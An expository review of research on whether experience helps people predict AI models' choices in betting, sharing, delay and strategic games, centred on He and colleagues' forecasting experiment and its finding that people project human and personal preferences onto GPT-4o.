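# Does hands-on experience teach users to predict an AI model's decision tendencies?

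## What counts as predicting a model's decision tendencies?

People first used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to answer questions and draft documents. They now also let these models make financial decisions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, lending and household saving among the uses. Letting a model decide or act on one's behalf is called delegation, and anyone who delegates needs some idea of what the model will do. People might learn this by using the model, or they might go on assuming, however long they use it, that it chooses as people in general would, or as they would themselves.

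Suppose a user gives an assistant 100 tokens, worth ten cents in all, and tells it to decide how many to bet. The bet has a 35% chance of returning three tokens for each one staked and a 65% chance of returning nothing. Staking everything returns 105 tokens on average, slightly more than keeping them, but usually leaves the user with nothing. A cautious person would stake little and a bold one might stake everything, and neither would be making a mistake. There is also no single correct answer if the assistant has to divide 100 tokens between the user and a stranger. Both tasks come from an experiment on people's forecasts by He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*.

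A model's decision tendency is how it usually chooses when no answer is simply correct. It covers how much the model gambles, how much it gives away and how long it will wait for a larger reward.

### Tendency and reliability

Reliability, or how often a system succeeds at tasks that have a correct answer, is a different property from its decision tendencies. Buchanan and Foster similarly distinguish factual questions, where a model can be judged against a known answer, from trade-offs between competing ends, which are settled by preference rather than analysis. A person can know a lot about one property and nothing about the other. For example, someone who has checked an assistant's arithmetic for a year may know that it errs once in a thousand sums but have no idea whether it would stake 10 tokens or 90.

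In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference mathematically. They start from a standard formula in test theory, which gives the probability of success on a task as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the system's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. In this formula, more ability never lowers the probability of success. For propensities, by which they mean systematic tendencies in behaviour, they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit. Success is then likely only between the limits, because a system can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15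 and $5. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one chooses the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages.

That example treats the highest average payoff as the right answer. No such standard exists for a user who would rather have the certain $10, and who instead needs to know which option the model will take. "Propensity" is also a broader term than "decision tendency". In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled test questions for 28 propensities. These include risk aversion, altruism and temporal discounting (how fast a reward loses value the longer it is delayed), but also extraversion and conformity, which concern style and values more than any particular choice.

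The two properties also differ in how easily users can observe them. A user can recognize a wrong sum by checking it, but a bet of 20 tokens isn't plainly right or wrong, and its outcome mostly reflects luck. The user learns about the tendency only by noticing the size of the stake and comparing it with what they expected. The relevant feedback is therefore seeing what a model did after predicting it or relying on it, and hours of ordinary use may include very little of this.

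### What a forecast has to specify

A model does not have one fixed answer to a question. At each step it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. If only two answers are possible, A and B, with scores *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, the probability of A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)/τ)).

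The temperature τ controls how much chance enters the draw. With a score gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, the model picks A 73% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and near zero the model picks A almost every time. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, its choice can also vary because each run may produce different reasoning.

A user is trying to predict a distribution over repeated runs, and a single run can mislead. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), 1,000 runs of a simulated purchase gave nearly the same average market share whether the researchers counted the model's sampled choices or used its underlying probabilities, but the sampled choices varied much more. In other cases, the answers barely vary. One model in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gave the maximum rating on every trial that contained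 the word "only", even at a temperature of 1. Running one model a thousand times is therefore very different from polling a thousand people, whose answers vary because the people themselves differ.

Whether a prediction counts as right can depend on the measure. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play a two-player game in which each player picks one of two actions. One player wants the picks to match, and the other wants them to differ. When the payoffs favoured neither action, Google's Gemma 4, playing the side that wants a match, picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so the pooled result was an even split. A person who predicted "fifty-fifty" would have been exactly right about the pooled result but wrong about every individual prompt.

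A forecast also has to be about a specific model. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and fitted each model's choices with the formula *V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is now the standard deviation of that return, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and another an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen's β, the second portfolio scores higher, 8.8 against 5.6. With Ministral's, the first scores higher, 4.4 against 0.1. A user who knew only that both models are cautious couldn't predict which portfolio either one would pick.

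The prompt also affects what a model chooses. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested split money close to evenly, but shifted toward self-interest when the task was reframed. A prediction is easier to check if it specifies the instructions, the model version and the expected choice, such as an average stake of 30 out of 100 tokens. Prediction accuracy is how close the prediction comes to the choice the model makes. Even an accurate average may not match any single run, because a model that stakes nothing half the time and 60 tokens the other half also averages 30.

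### Two ways of projecting

He and colleagues distinguish two errors people might make in such forecasts. In anthropomorphic projection, people expect a model to choose more like the average person than it does. In self-projection, they expect it to choose as they would.

A hypothetical example shows how the two errors differ. Suppose people give a stranger 25 of 100 tokens on average, and a model gives 50. Mara would give 10 and Tom would give 40. If both predict that the model will give 25, they are projecting the average person onto it, and their own habits play no part. If Mara predicts 40 and Tom predicts 60, their average is correct, so there is no anthropomorphic projection. But Mara, who gives less than most people, has guessed too low, and Tom, who gives more, has guessed too high. If Mara predicts 10 and Tom predicts 40, they make both errors. Tom then misses by only 10 tokens and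 Mara by 40, even though he knows no more about the model than she does, because his own choice happens to be closer to the model's.

This is why a study of forecasts needs to record both what the forecasters would do themselves and what people do on average. It also means experience could correct one error but not the other. For example, users might learn that models are more generous than people, which would raise everyone's forecast without narrowing the gap between the Maras and the Toms.

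### Accuracy, confidence and willingness to delegate

Experience here means past use of a model, whether people report it, usage records show it or an experiment supplies it. It could change how accurately people forecast the model's decisions, how sure they feel, or how much they are willing to delegate to the model. Researchers often measure only one of these, and readers can easily mistake the result for evidence about the others.

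Users' accuracy in predicting a model, their confidence in those predictions and their willingness to delegate can easily change in different directions. A user who discovers that an assistant stakes far more than they would like can predict it better and will probably delegate less. Another, after a few surprises, may make better guesses but feel less sure of them. A third sees the assistant win six bets out of ten and becomes sure of understanding it without noticing how much it stakes. That user's calibration has worsened, where calibration is the match between what people believe about a system, or how sure they are, and how the system behaves. Wrong beliefs can also make people more willing to delegate. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, both kinds of projection lead people to delegate too much.

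In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or another person. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Five minutes was enough to change people's willingness to use an AI, but the experiment doesn't show whether they understood the chatbot any better, because they didn't have to forecast anything. It also didn't concern a model's choices about money or risk.

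In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and forecast how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Their forecasts correlated positively with the measured values on all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse, but were on average too high or too low on eleven. For example, people expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the measurements showed, and less sycophancy and seriousness. The measured values came from the model's internal activity, not from its conversations. One group then saw a chart of the predicted traits before chatting. That group ended with higher trust, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, but was no more confident that it could predict unintended behaviour. The trust result is weak because the change in trust over the chat did not differ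 significantly between the groups. Everyone made their forecasts before the chart was shown, so the experiment cannot show whether it improved accuracy.

People who understand a system better can even supervise it less well. A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to anticipate its behavior. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how it works. They showed each of 48 people a video designed to produce one of the two models, then had them write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Those who learned how the system worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but they also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an eight-person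 pilot had suggested the opposite, and bad grammar reflects a system's reliability rather than its decision tendencies. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that someone who understands a system will notice its errors.

### How one would test it

In an ideal test, researchers would recruit people with little experience of a particular model, record what they would choose in a set of decisions, and ask them to forecast what the model would choose. They would then randomly assign participants to different amounts of use, such as none, a week, or three months. At the end, everyone would forecast the model's choices in decisions they had never seen it make, and the researchers would score those forecasts against many runs of the same version under a stated prompt. Participants would also say how sure they were and decide, with real money at stake, which decisions to hand over to the model.

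Random assignment matters because heavy users differ from light users in many ways besides hours of practice. Testing people on unseen decisions matters because a person can memorise that the model gave 50 tokens last time without knowing how it would handle a bet. Hours of use are also a poor measure of how much feedback people get on the model's decisions. Someone who uses a model to tidy up emails for three months may never see it make a risky choice, so a thorough test would vary what people use the model for as well as how much they use it.

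Shi and colleagues ran a randomised 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial had the length and randomisation needed to test whether use teaches prediction, but the researchers varied the topic of conversation rather than the amount of use. They also measured whom participants wanted to talk to afterwards and didn't measure what they expected the model to do.

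Most of the available evidence comes from weaker designs. The easiest is to ask existing users how often they use AI tools, as He and colleagues did in days per week, and then compare the forecasts of frequent and occasional users. Any difference could reflect reverse causation, since people who already predict a model well may find it more useful and so use it more. Finding no difference is also hard to interpret, because people misremember how much they use a tool, which can hide a real effect, and they may have seen the model make few choices they could learn from.

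In short feedback experiments, the researcher decides who sees which examples, so people's own choices about what to use don't bias the results. The drawback is that participants get little time. Karny and colleagues allowed ten minutes of chat, and participants in both groups complained that it was too little. When people do learn in such an experiment, they learn from examples that someone has selected for them, which is more help than they get in everyday use.

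Companies' usage logs can follow large numbers of people for months, on work they care about, and show which tasks they delegate and how often they step in. But the logs don't record what users expect the model to do. If users let a model act unsupervised more often as the months pass, they may have learned to predict what it will do. They may also have come to trust it without learning that, or grown tired of approving each step. Or the users who disliked its choices may have left, so the later records don't include them.

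## How accurately do people predict what a model will choose?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by He and colleagues, who asked people to predict a model's choices and then compared the predictions with its actual choices. The experiment concerns decision tendencies, not reliability or trust.

### Nine choices and ten forecasts

In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first made nine decisions for themselves, with small sums of real money at stake. Two were bets, one of 100 tokens and one of 200. In another, they stated how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four more, they chose how many tokens to give to a stranger. The stranger received two tokens for each token given in one of these four decisions, and half a token in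 another.

The remaining two decisions involved strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 80 tokens if they cooperate and 70 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 90 and leaves the other with 60. Defecting earns a player 10 tokens more whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a guessing game, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins 5,000 tokens, or five dollars.

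The researchers then told participants that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions on a user's behalf, and showed them the chatbot's instructions. Participants forecast its average answer to each question, and to a tenth question, about sharing 200 tokens, that they had not been asked themselves. Each forecast within 10% of the true average earned them 100 tokens, or ten cents. They got no feedback until the end, so they made every forecast without having seen the chatbot make any of these choices.

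The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible first tokens of its reply and averaged them over 100 runs, instead of sampling individual answers. Before collecting any data, they committed to the target model, sample size and main analyses in a plan titled *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

### Forecasts stayed close to the average person

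The table gives the averages from He and colleagues. Amounts are in tokens, except that the prisoner's dilemma row shows the percentage who cooperated and the guessing game row shows the number picked. The last column, the self-projection slope, shows how much a forecast rises for each one-unit increase in the forecaster's own choice.

| Task | People's own choice | Forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection slope |
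|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Price of a 30-day delay | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Share 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Share 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Share 100, gift doubled | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Share 100, gift halved | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
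| Prisoner's dilemma | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Share 200 tokens (forecast only) | – | 62.3 | 95.8 | – | – |

Relative prediction accuracy compares two distances. If *P* is the average forecast, *Y* the model's average choice and *X* the average human choice, it equals

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

A score of 1 means the average forecast matched the model's choice exactly, 0 means it matched the average person's own choice, and 0.5 means it was equally far from both. When participants shared 100 tokens, they gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68. It gave 48.94. The forecast therefore missed the model's choice by 17.26 tokens and the average person's by 4.41. The score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or about 0.20, which means people anticipated about a fifth of the difference between themselves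 and the model.

That was the best of the nine results. The scores ranged from 0.08 in the guessing game to 0.20, and all 95% confidence intervals lay below 0.5. This is the evidence for anthropomorphic projection. For example, people expected GPT-4o to be a little more generous than they were themselves, but it was nearly twice as generous.

One of the scores overstates how well people predicted the model, because the formula ignores direction. In the 100-token bet, people staked 32 tokens and expected GPT-4o to stake slightly more, 36, but it staked only 12. The task still scores 0.15, about the same as tasks in which the average forecast was at least in the right direction. Since the formula cannot produce a negative number, a small positive score on its own does not show that people knew anything about the model. In the other eight tasks, the average forecast differed from the human average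 in the right direction, though never by much.

The researchers detected 33 participants, or 11%, copying text from the page, possibly to paste it into a chatbot. Their forecasts had errors about 15% smaller than everyone else's. Excluding them lowers the score in the 100-token sharing task from 0.20 to 0.17, so the main results probably overstate slightly how well people can predict unaided.

He and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the errors. People may believe that developers build models to behave like humans, or they may find the forecast so hard that they fall back on a simple default. If a mistaken belief in human-like AI caused the errors, participants who agreed that AI decisions are on average similar to human ones should have made larger errors. Instead, their errors in forecasting GPT-4o were about 8% smaller. The difference is small and only a correlation, so it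 doesn't rule out the first explanation.

### Forecasts also followed the forecaster's own choices

To detect self-projection, which can cancel out in an average, the researchers fitted a straight line for each task relating participants' own choices to their forecasts. If forecasts had nothing to do with people's own preferences, the line would be flat. All nine slopes were positive, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In the 100-token sharing task, participants who gave away 10 more tokens predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more.

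The lowest slope, 0.15, came from the prisoner's dilemma. Participants could only cooperate or defect, so the slope means that cooperators put GPT-4o's chance of cooperating 15 percentage points higher than defectors did.

He and colleagues combine both kinds of projection in one formula. A person's forecast equals

ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + *r* × (model's choice − average human choice),

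plus random error. The slope ρ measures self-projection. The number *r* is how much of the difference between the model and the average person people anticipate, and relative prediction accuracy is an estimate of it. With the values from the 100-token sharing task, the formula predicts that someone who gives nothing will forecast 22 tokens, and someone who gives half will forecast 40. Both are below the 49 that GPT-4o gave, because *r* is small. They are also 17 tokens apart, although both people are forecasting the same answer from the same model, because ρ is not zero.

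People's forecasts seem to depend on their idea of what a typical person would do, as well as on their own preferences and whatever they know of the model. If each person only mixed what they would do with what the model really does, ρ and *r* would add up to 1. In the data they added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and the 95% confidence interval for the sum was below 1 in every task.

The slopes may have a more mundane explanation, since participants made their own choices first and some could have remembered those numbers and entered them again. The tenth question, however, asked about 200 tokens, an amount nobody had made a choice about. People who had given 10 tokens more in the 100-token task predicted that GPT-4o would give about 8.5 more out of 200, a similar effect after adjusting for the larger sum. Each of the four sharing choices explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in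 these forecasts, while the two betting choices explained 4% and less than 1%. More generous people therefore expected a more generous model, while boldness had little relation to the forecasts. This rules out simple copying of a number, but participants could still have copied a rule, such as "I gave a quarter last time".

The slopes could be too low because people choose somewhat carelessly in small-stakes experiments, and random noise in their choices flattens the line. He and colleagues corrected for this using each participant's choices in related tasks, and obtained slopes between 0.41 and 0.55 for the betting and sharing tasks. Even so, people's own choices explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in forecasts for the nine main tasks, and two people with the same preferences often gave very different forecasts.

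Taking longer over a forecast helped only a little. The slope was about 0.06 lower among people who spent more than the median time on a task. The researchers did not find that frequent users of AI tools forecast more accurately than occasional users.

### The same forecast can be right for one model and wrong for another

Participants knew only that they were forecasting "an AI chatbot", so the researchers compared the forecasts with the choices of three other models as well as GPT-4o: OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The four models differed widely. When asked to share 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave 49, GPT-4o-mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

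The forecasts did even worse against Gemini 1.5 Pro than against GPT-4o in most tasks, with scores from 0.03 to 0.18. They scored above 0.5 in three tasks against GPT-4o-mini and in two against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average forecast for sharing 100 tokens, 31.68, was almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini, scoring 0.94.

These results don't show that people understand GPT-4o-mini better, because every comparison uses the same forecasts and changes only the target model. If people expect any chatbot to act roughly like a person, they will be right about whichever model happens to do so. A high score against a single model is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless the forecasters can also say how that model differs from others.

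Other experiments also suggest that no single correction would fix people's forecasts. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from four families with human players. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did when dividing money. But in a game where players open boxes for money and lose everything if they open the one with a bomb, GPT and Llama took fewer risks than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen took more. A user could predict how models divide money fairly well by assuming they are generous, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in the 100-token task. No similar rule would work for predicting how much risk models take.

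### People project onto other people just as much

Researchers have long found self-projection in how people predict each other. To test whether it is stronger with AI, He and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2025 with 300 new participants, who predicted other participants' average choices instead of a chatbot's.

The slopes were again positive in every task, from 0.22 to 0.59. The ratio of the slope for GPT-4o to the slope for people ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 and averaged 0.87. So people projected their own choices onto the chatbot about as much as onto each other, if anything slightly less.

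Their average forecasts, however, were far better. In the 100-token sharing task, the new participants gave 20.1 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 23.9. In the guessing game, they picked 49.3 on average and predicted that others would pick 48.5. With all nine tasks on a 0 to 100 scale, the average forecast was off by about 2 points for other people's choices and about 25 for GPT-4o's.

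Some of this accuracy requires no insight into other people. If everyone assumed that others would choose exactly as they do, each person's forecast would be wrong, often badly, but the average forecast would equal the average choice, because both would average the same numbers. The same assumption does not guarantee an accurate average forecast of a model's choices. A person's own choice is also at least some evidence of what other people will choose, since people resemble one another in many ways, but it is no evidence of how a model will answer a fixed prompt.

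The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They ran the two experiments eight months apart with different groups, and the second group was older, averaging 44 years instead of 37, and gave away less. But these differences are small compared with the gap between 2 points and 25.

### How far the result carries to current models

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the test used it in an unusual way. The prompt demanded only a number, so GPT-4o answered without first reasoning in writing. Many current models reason at length before they choose, and might well choose differently. Participants also didn't know which model they were forecasting, so the experiment fairly tests what people expect from chatbots in general, but anyone who knew a particular assistant's habits couldn't use that knowledge.

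The payments may also have shifted individual forecasts. A bonus for coming within 10% of the average encourages people to enter the single answer they think most likely. Someone who thought the chatbot would probably give half, but might give nothing, would do best to enter half, even though the average they actually expected was lower. But the bonus seems unlikely to explain why the average forecast stayed near the human average in tasks as different as sharing, waiting and guessing.

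He and colleagues expect the two errors to change differently as models improve. Anthropomorphic projection depends on the gap between a model and the average person, and newer models might come closer to what people expect. Self-projection doesn't depend on that gap. When two people forecast the same model's answer to the same prompt, any systematic difference that follows their own tastes is an error, however good the model is, because both are predicting the same answer. The researchers therefore expect this bias to appear whenever people with different preferences forecast the same response.

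The argument is convincing about what would count as an error, but less convincing about whether people will keep making it. If everyone learned that a certain model always splits money evenly, they would all predict an even split and the slope would fall to zero. Self-projection should persist from one model to the next only if people remain unsure what models do. It may also be partly correct when an assistant is personalised, because an assistant that has learned its user's tastes may choose somewhat as the user would.

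A repeat with newer models would help settle this, but no one appears to have published one with a 2026 model. Three other studies address related questions, but they use different models and measures, and none tests the same kind of forecast.

### Some players expect models to be more rational than people

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that also used the guessing game. Seventy-two university students played it in groups of three in April 2024, for a prize of £3. They played first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, without learning any results in between.

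A player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A player who expects high numbers should choose a lower one, but if the others reason the same way, they will also go lower, and the player should go lower still. If everyone kept reasoning this way, they would all choose zero. Few people go that far, so a player who picks zero usually expects opponents to reason better than most people do.

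The students picked 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models, and the share who picked zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Half the students picked a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% picked a higher one, by about 7 points.

When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked for reasons, six of the eleven students who had picked zero mentioned the models' ability to reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate so that all the players could share the prize. This is surprising because the prize is fixed, so cooperation cannot increase it. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks were over-represented in both groups.

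The students were all wrong about their opponents. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 had both picked 50 when asked the same question. This was well above the students' own picks, so the models played less like a perfect reasoner than the students did.

The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 wins when both opponents pick 50. If a student picked zero, the average would be 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Unless they looked up what the models had picked, the students could have collected their prize still believing that they had judged the models correctly. The students' numbers are also weak evidence of what they believed, since a student who expected both models to pick 50 could have picked almost any lower number.

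The order of play weakens the result somewhat, because every student faced people before models and may have understood the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, the version against people came at the start. Without that session, the difference in average picks shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The difference in the share of zeros remains about as large (16.7% versus 5.6%), but with fewer students it also falls just short of significance.

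These students made almost the opposite mistake from the online participants in He and colleagues' experiment. Those participants expected GPT-4o to reason about as far as people do, but it went further. They predicted that it would pick 48.6, close to their own average of 50.7, and it picked 24.1. Some of the students expected models to reason further than people, and the models didn't. This difference could be because the students were mostly from quantitative subjects, faced older models, or were playing to win instead of forecasting. Whatever the reason, some people misjudge models because they start from a stereotype of the perfectly logical machine, not because of anthropomorphic projection. The guessing game is also partly a test of skill, so this stereotype may concern what models can do more than what they prefer.

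### What people think a model should do

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people expect in the sense of a standard, as when a parent expects a child to share. In two experiments, they asked 2,658 people how socially appropriate various decisions would be if a person made them, or if a language model made them on a person's behalf. They paid participants for giving the same rating as most other participants, in order to measure shared standards instead of private opinions.

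In the first experiment, British participants rated the appropriateness of eleven ways of splitting £10, from giving the other person nothing to giving them everything. The even split was rated highest on average, whether a person or a model had made it. But people rated eight of the eleven splits, including the even one, as less appropriate when they came from a model. The gap was largest for giving £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was larger for stingy splits than for generous ones.

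The second experiment used American participants and a game in which the player who receives an offer can reject it, leaving both players with nothing. Participants thought rejecting a stingy offer was about equally appropriate whether a model or a person had made it. They found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if a model had made it, perhaps because such an offer is unfair to the person the model is acting for. They didn't mind a model rejecting offers for its user any more than they minded a person doing so.

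These findings don't measure what people expect a model to do, but they allow a rough check on whether people predict its behaviour by asking what would be proper. If they did, they should have predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 50 of the 100 tokens, which would have been almost exactly right. Instead they predicted 32, much closer to what people actually give. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies were run in different countries with different instructions, but people seem to predict a chatbot's choices from how people behave and then judge those choices by how people ought to behave. A user could therefore correctly identify an even split as the fairest choice and still be surprised when the model makes it.

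### Agents that users instruct themselves

In all these experiments, the model had no information about the person predicting its choices. But people who delegate usually tell an assistant something about what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people can predict how well an assistant will choose for them once it has that information.

Between February and April 2026, 267 American participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions on how they liked to choose. The researchers set up two agents for each participant, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the participant's 13 choices and the other the instructions. The participant and both agents then chose a lottery from each of the same 13 new pairs. The researchers measured success by the match rate, the share of new pairs in which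 an agent chose the same lottery as its participant.

The agents that had seen past choices matched their users' choices 74% of the time, and the agents with written instructions did so 71% of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the user matched 65% of the time, so both kinds of information helped only a little. The instructions were part of the problem, because users found it hard to describe their own taste for risk, particularly those whose choices departed most often from the standard economic theory of choice under risk. When the researchers had Claude write the instructions from a user's choices instead, an agent that followed them matched 73% of the time.

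Participants also had to hand decisions to one of their two agents, and later guessed how many of their 13 choices each agent would match. They received a small payment for each correct guess. 82% had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their guesses were often wrong. Those who picked the agent with written instructions expected it to match more of their choices than the other agent, but on average it matched fewer. Those who picked the agent with past choices were right on average about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the agent that matched them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

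The 56% figure is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems. The agents differed by an average of three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13, so luck alone could make either one score higher. Participants also had not seen either agent choose anything before they picked. Their overestimates of the difference between the agents are better evidence of miscalibration, because a person who had no idea which agent was better could have said that the two would do about equally well.

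Ellis and Huang also didn't ask participants which lottery an agent would choose. Their evidence concerns how closely people think an agent will follow their preferences, which resembles a judgement of reliability where the user's own choices count as the correct answers. This evidence is still useful to anyone who delegates, and it shows that people can write an agent's instructions themselves and still not know how it will interpret them.

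That can also depend on the model. The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found similar match rates. They then gave agents both a user's past choices and the user's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user who switched models would have to revise their expectations, even if they gave both the same information.

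## Do frequent users and specialists predict models better?

The experiment by He and colleagues appears to be the only study that directly compares how well frequent and occasional users predict a model's choices. Its participants differed widely in how much they used AI.

### Frequent users projected themselves about as much

After making their forecasts, participants reported how many days a week they used AI tools, which tools they had tried and whether they paid for one. He and colleagues classed anyone who used the tools at least two days in a typical week as a heavy user. For each task, they estimated the self-projection slope separately for heavy users and everyone else. A lower slope among heavy users would mean that their forecasts followed their own choices less closely, which would suggest that experience weakens self-projection.

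With all nine tasks combined, the slope was 0.056 lower among heavy users (standard error 0.052), a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The slope was 0.001 lower among people who paid for an AI tool than among those who didn't (standard error 0.072). It was 0.082 higher among people who had ever used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini than among those who hadn't (standard error 0.040), so if anything, chatbot users projected more.

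The table gives the heavy-user comparison for each task, calculated from He and colleagues' estimates. The forecasts are those of someone whose own choice matched the average.

| Task | Slope, occasional users | Slope, heavy users | Forecast, occasional users | Forecast, heavy users | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 0.24 | 0.51 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 11.8 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 0.38 | 0.51 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 123.1 |
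| Price of a 30-day delay | 0.52 | 0.40 | 286.7 | 276.7 | 174.9 |
| Share 100 tokens | 0.44 | 0.26 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Share 300 tokens | 0.48 | 0.39 | 88.2 | 92.8 | 142.6 |
| Share 100, gift doubled | 0.61 | 0.38 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 64.0 |
| Share 100, gift halved | 0.50 | 0.26 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.15 | 0.15 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 10.1 |
| Guessing game | 0.52 | 0.29 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 24.1 |

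Heavy users had lower slopes in all four sharing tasks and higher slopes in both bets. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the two clearest, in the 100-token bet and the guessing game, point in opposite directions. People may still learn something about how models share money and nothing about how they gamble. The prisoner's dilemma, where the slopes hardly differed, gets about 30% of the weight in the combined estimate, because participants could only cooperate or defect and their choices therefore varied more than in any other task.

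The forecasts in the table are relevant to anthropomorphic projection. Heavy users' forecasts were closer to GPT-4o's choice than occasional users' forecasts in six tasks and further away in three. Even in heavy users' best task, their error was only about a seventh smaller than that of occasional users, and the difference in forecasts was not statistically significant in any task.

He and colleagues also measured each participant's average error, with every task on a 0 to 100 scale. The typical error was about 34 points. After adjusting for attitudes to AI and for copying text, they found that heavy users' errors were 0.13 points smaller (standard error 1.33). Errors were 1.42 points smaller for people who had used ChatGPT than for those who hadn't (standard error 1.85), and 2.90 points larger for paying users than for non-payers (standard error 2.34). The researchers again found no clear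 benefit from experience when they scored the forecasts against the other three models.

### What this comparison can and cannot rule out

The self-projection result is only weak evidence that experience makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for heavy users runs from a slope 0.16 lower to one about 0.05 higher. The typical slope is about 0.4, so experience could reduce self-projection by as much as 40% without this analysis detecting it.

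The true uncertainty is probably even larger. The standard errors come from only nine tasks, and the method treats one person's answers to different tasks as independent, although someone who expects a chatbot to be generous in one task probably expects the same in others. The same problem weakens the finding that people who had used text chatbots projected more. That difference is about two standard errors, which is usually just enough for statistical significance, but not if the nine tasks are counted as nine observations. Few participants seem never to have used text chatbots, since the estimates for that group are about three times as uncertain as those for the whole sample.

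The accuracy result is more informative. Its confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about 2.7 points on an average error of 34, or 8%, so heavy users, as He and colleagues defined them, had no large advantage.

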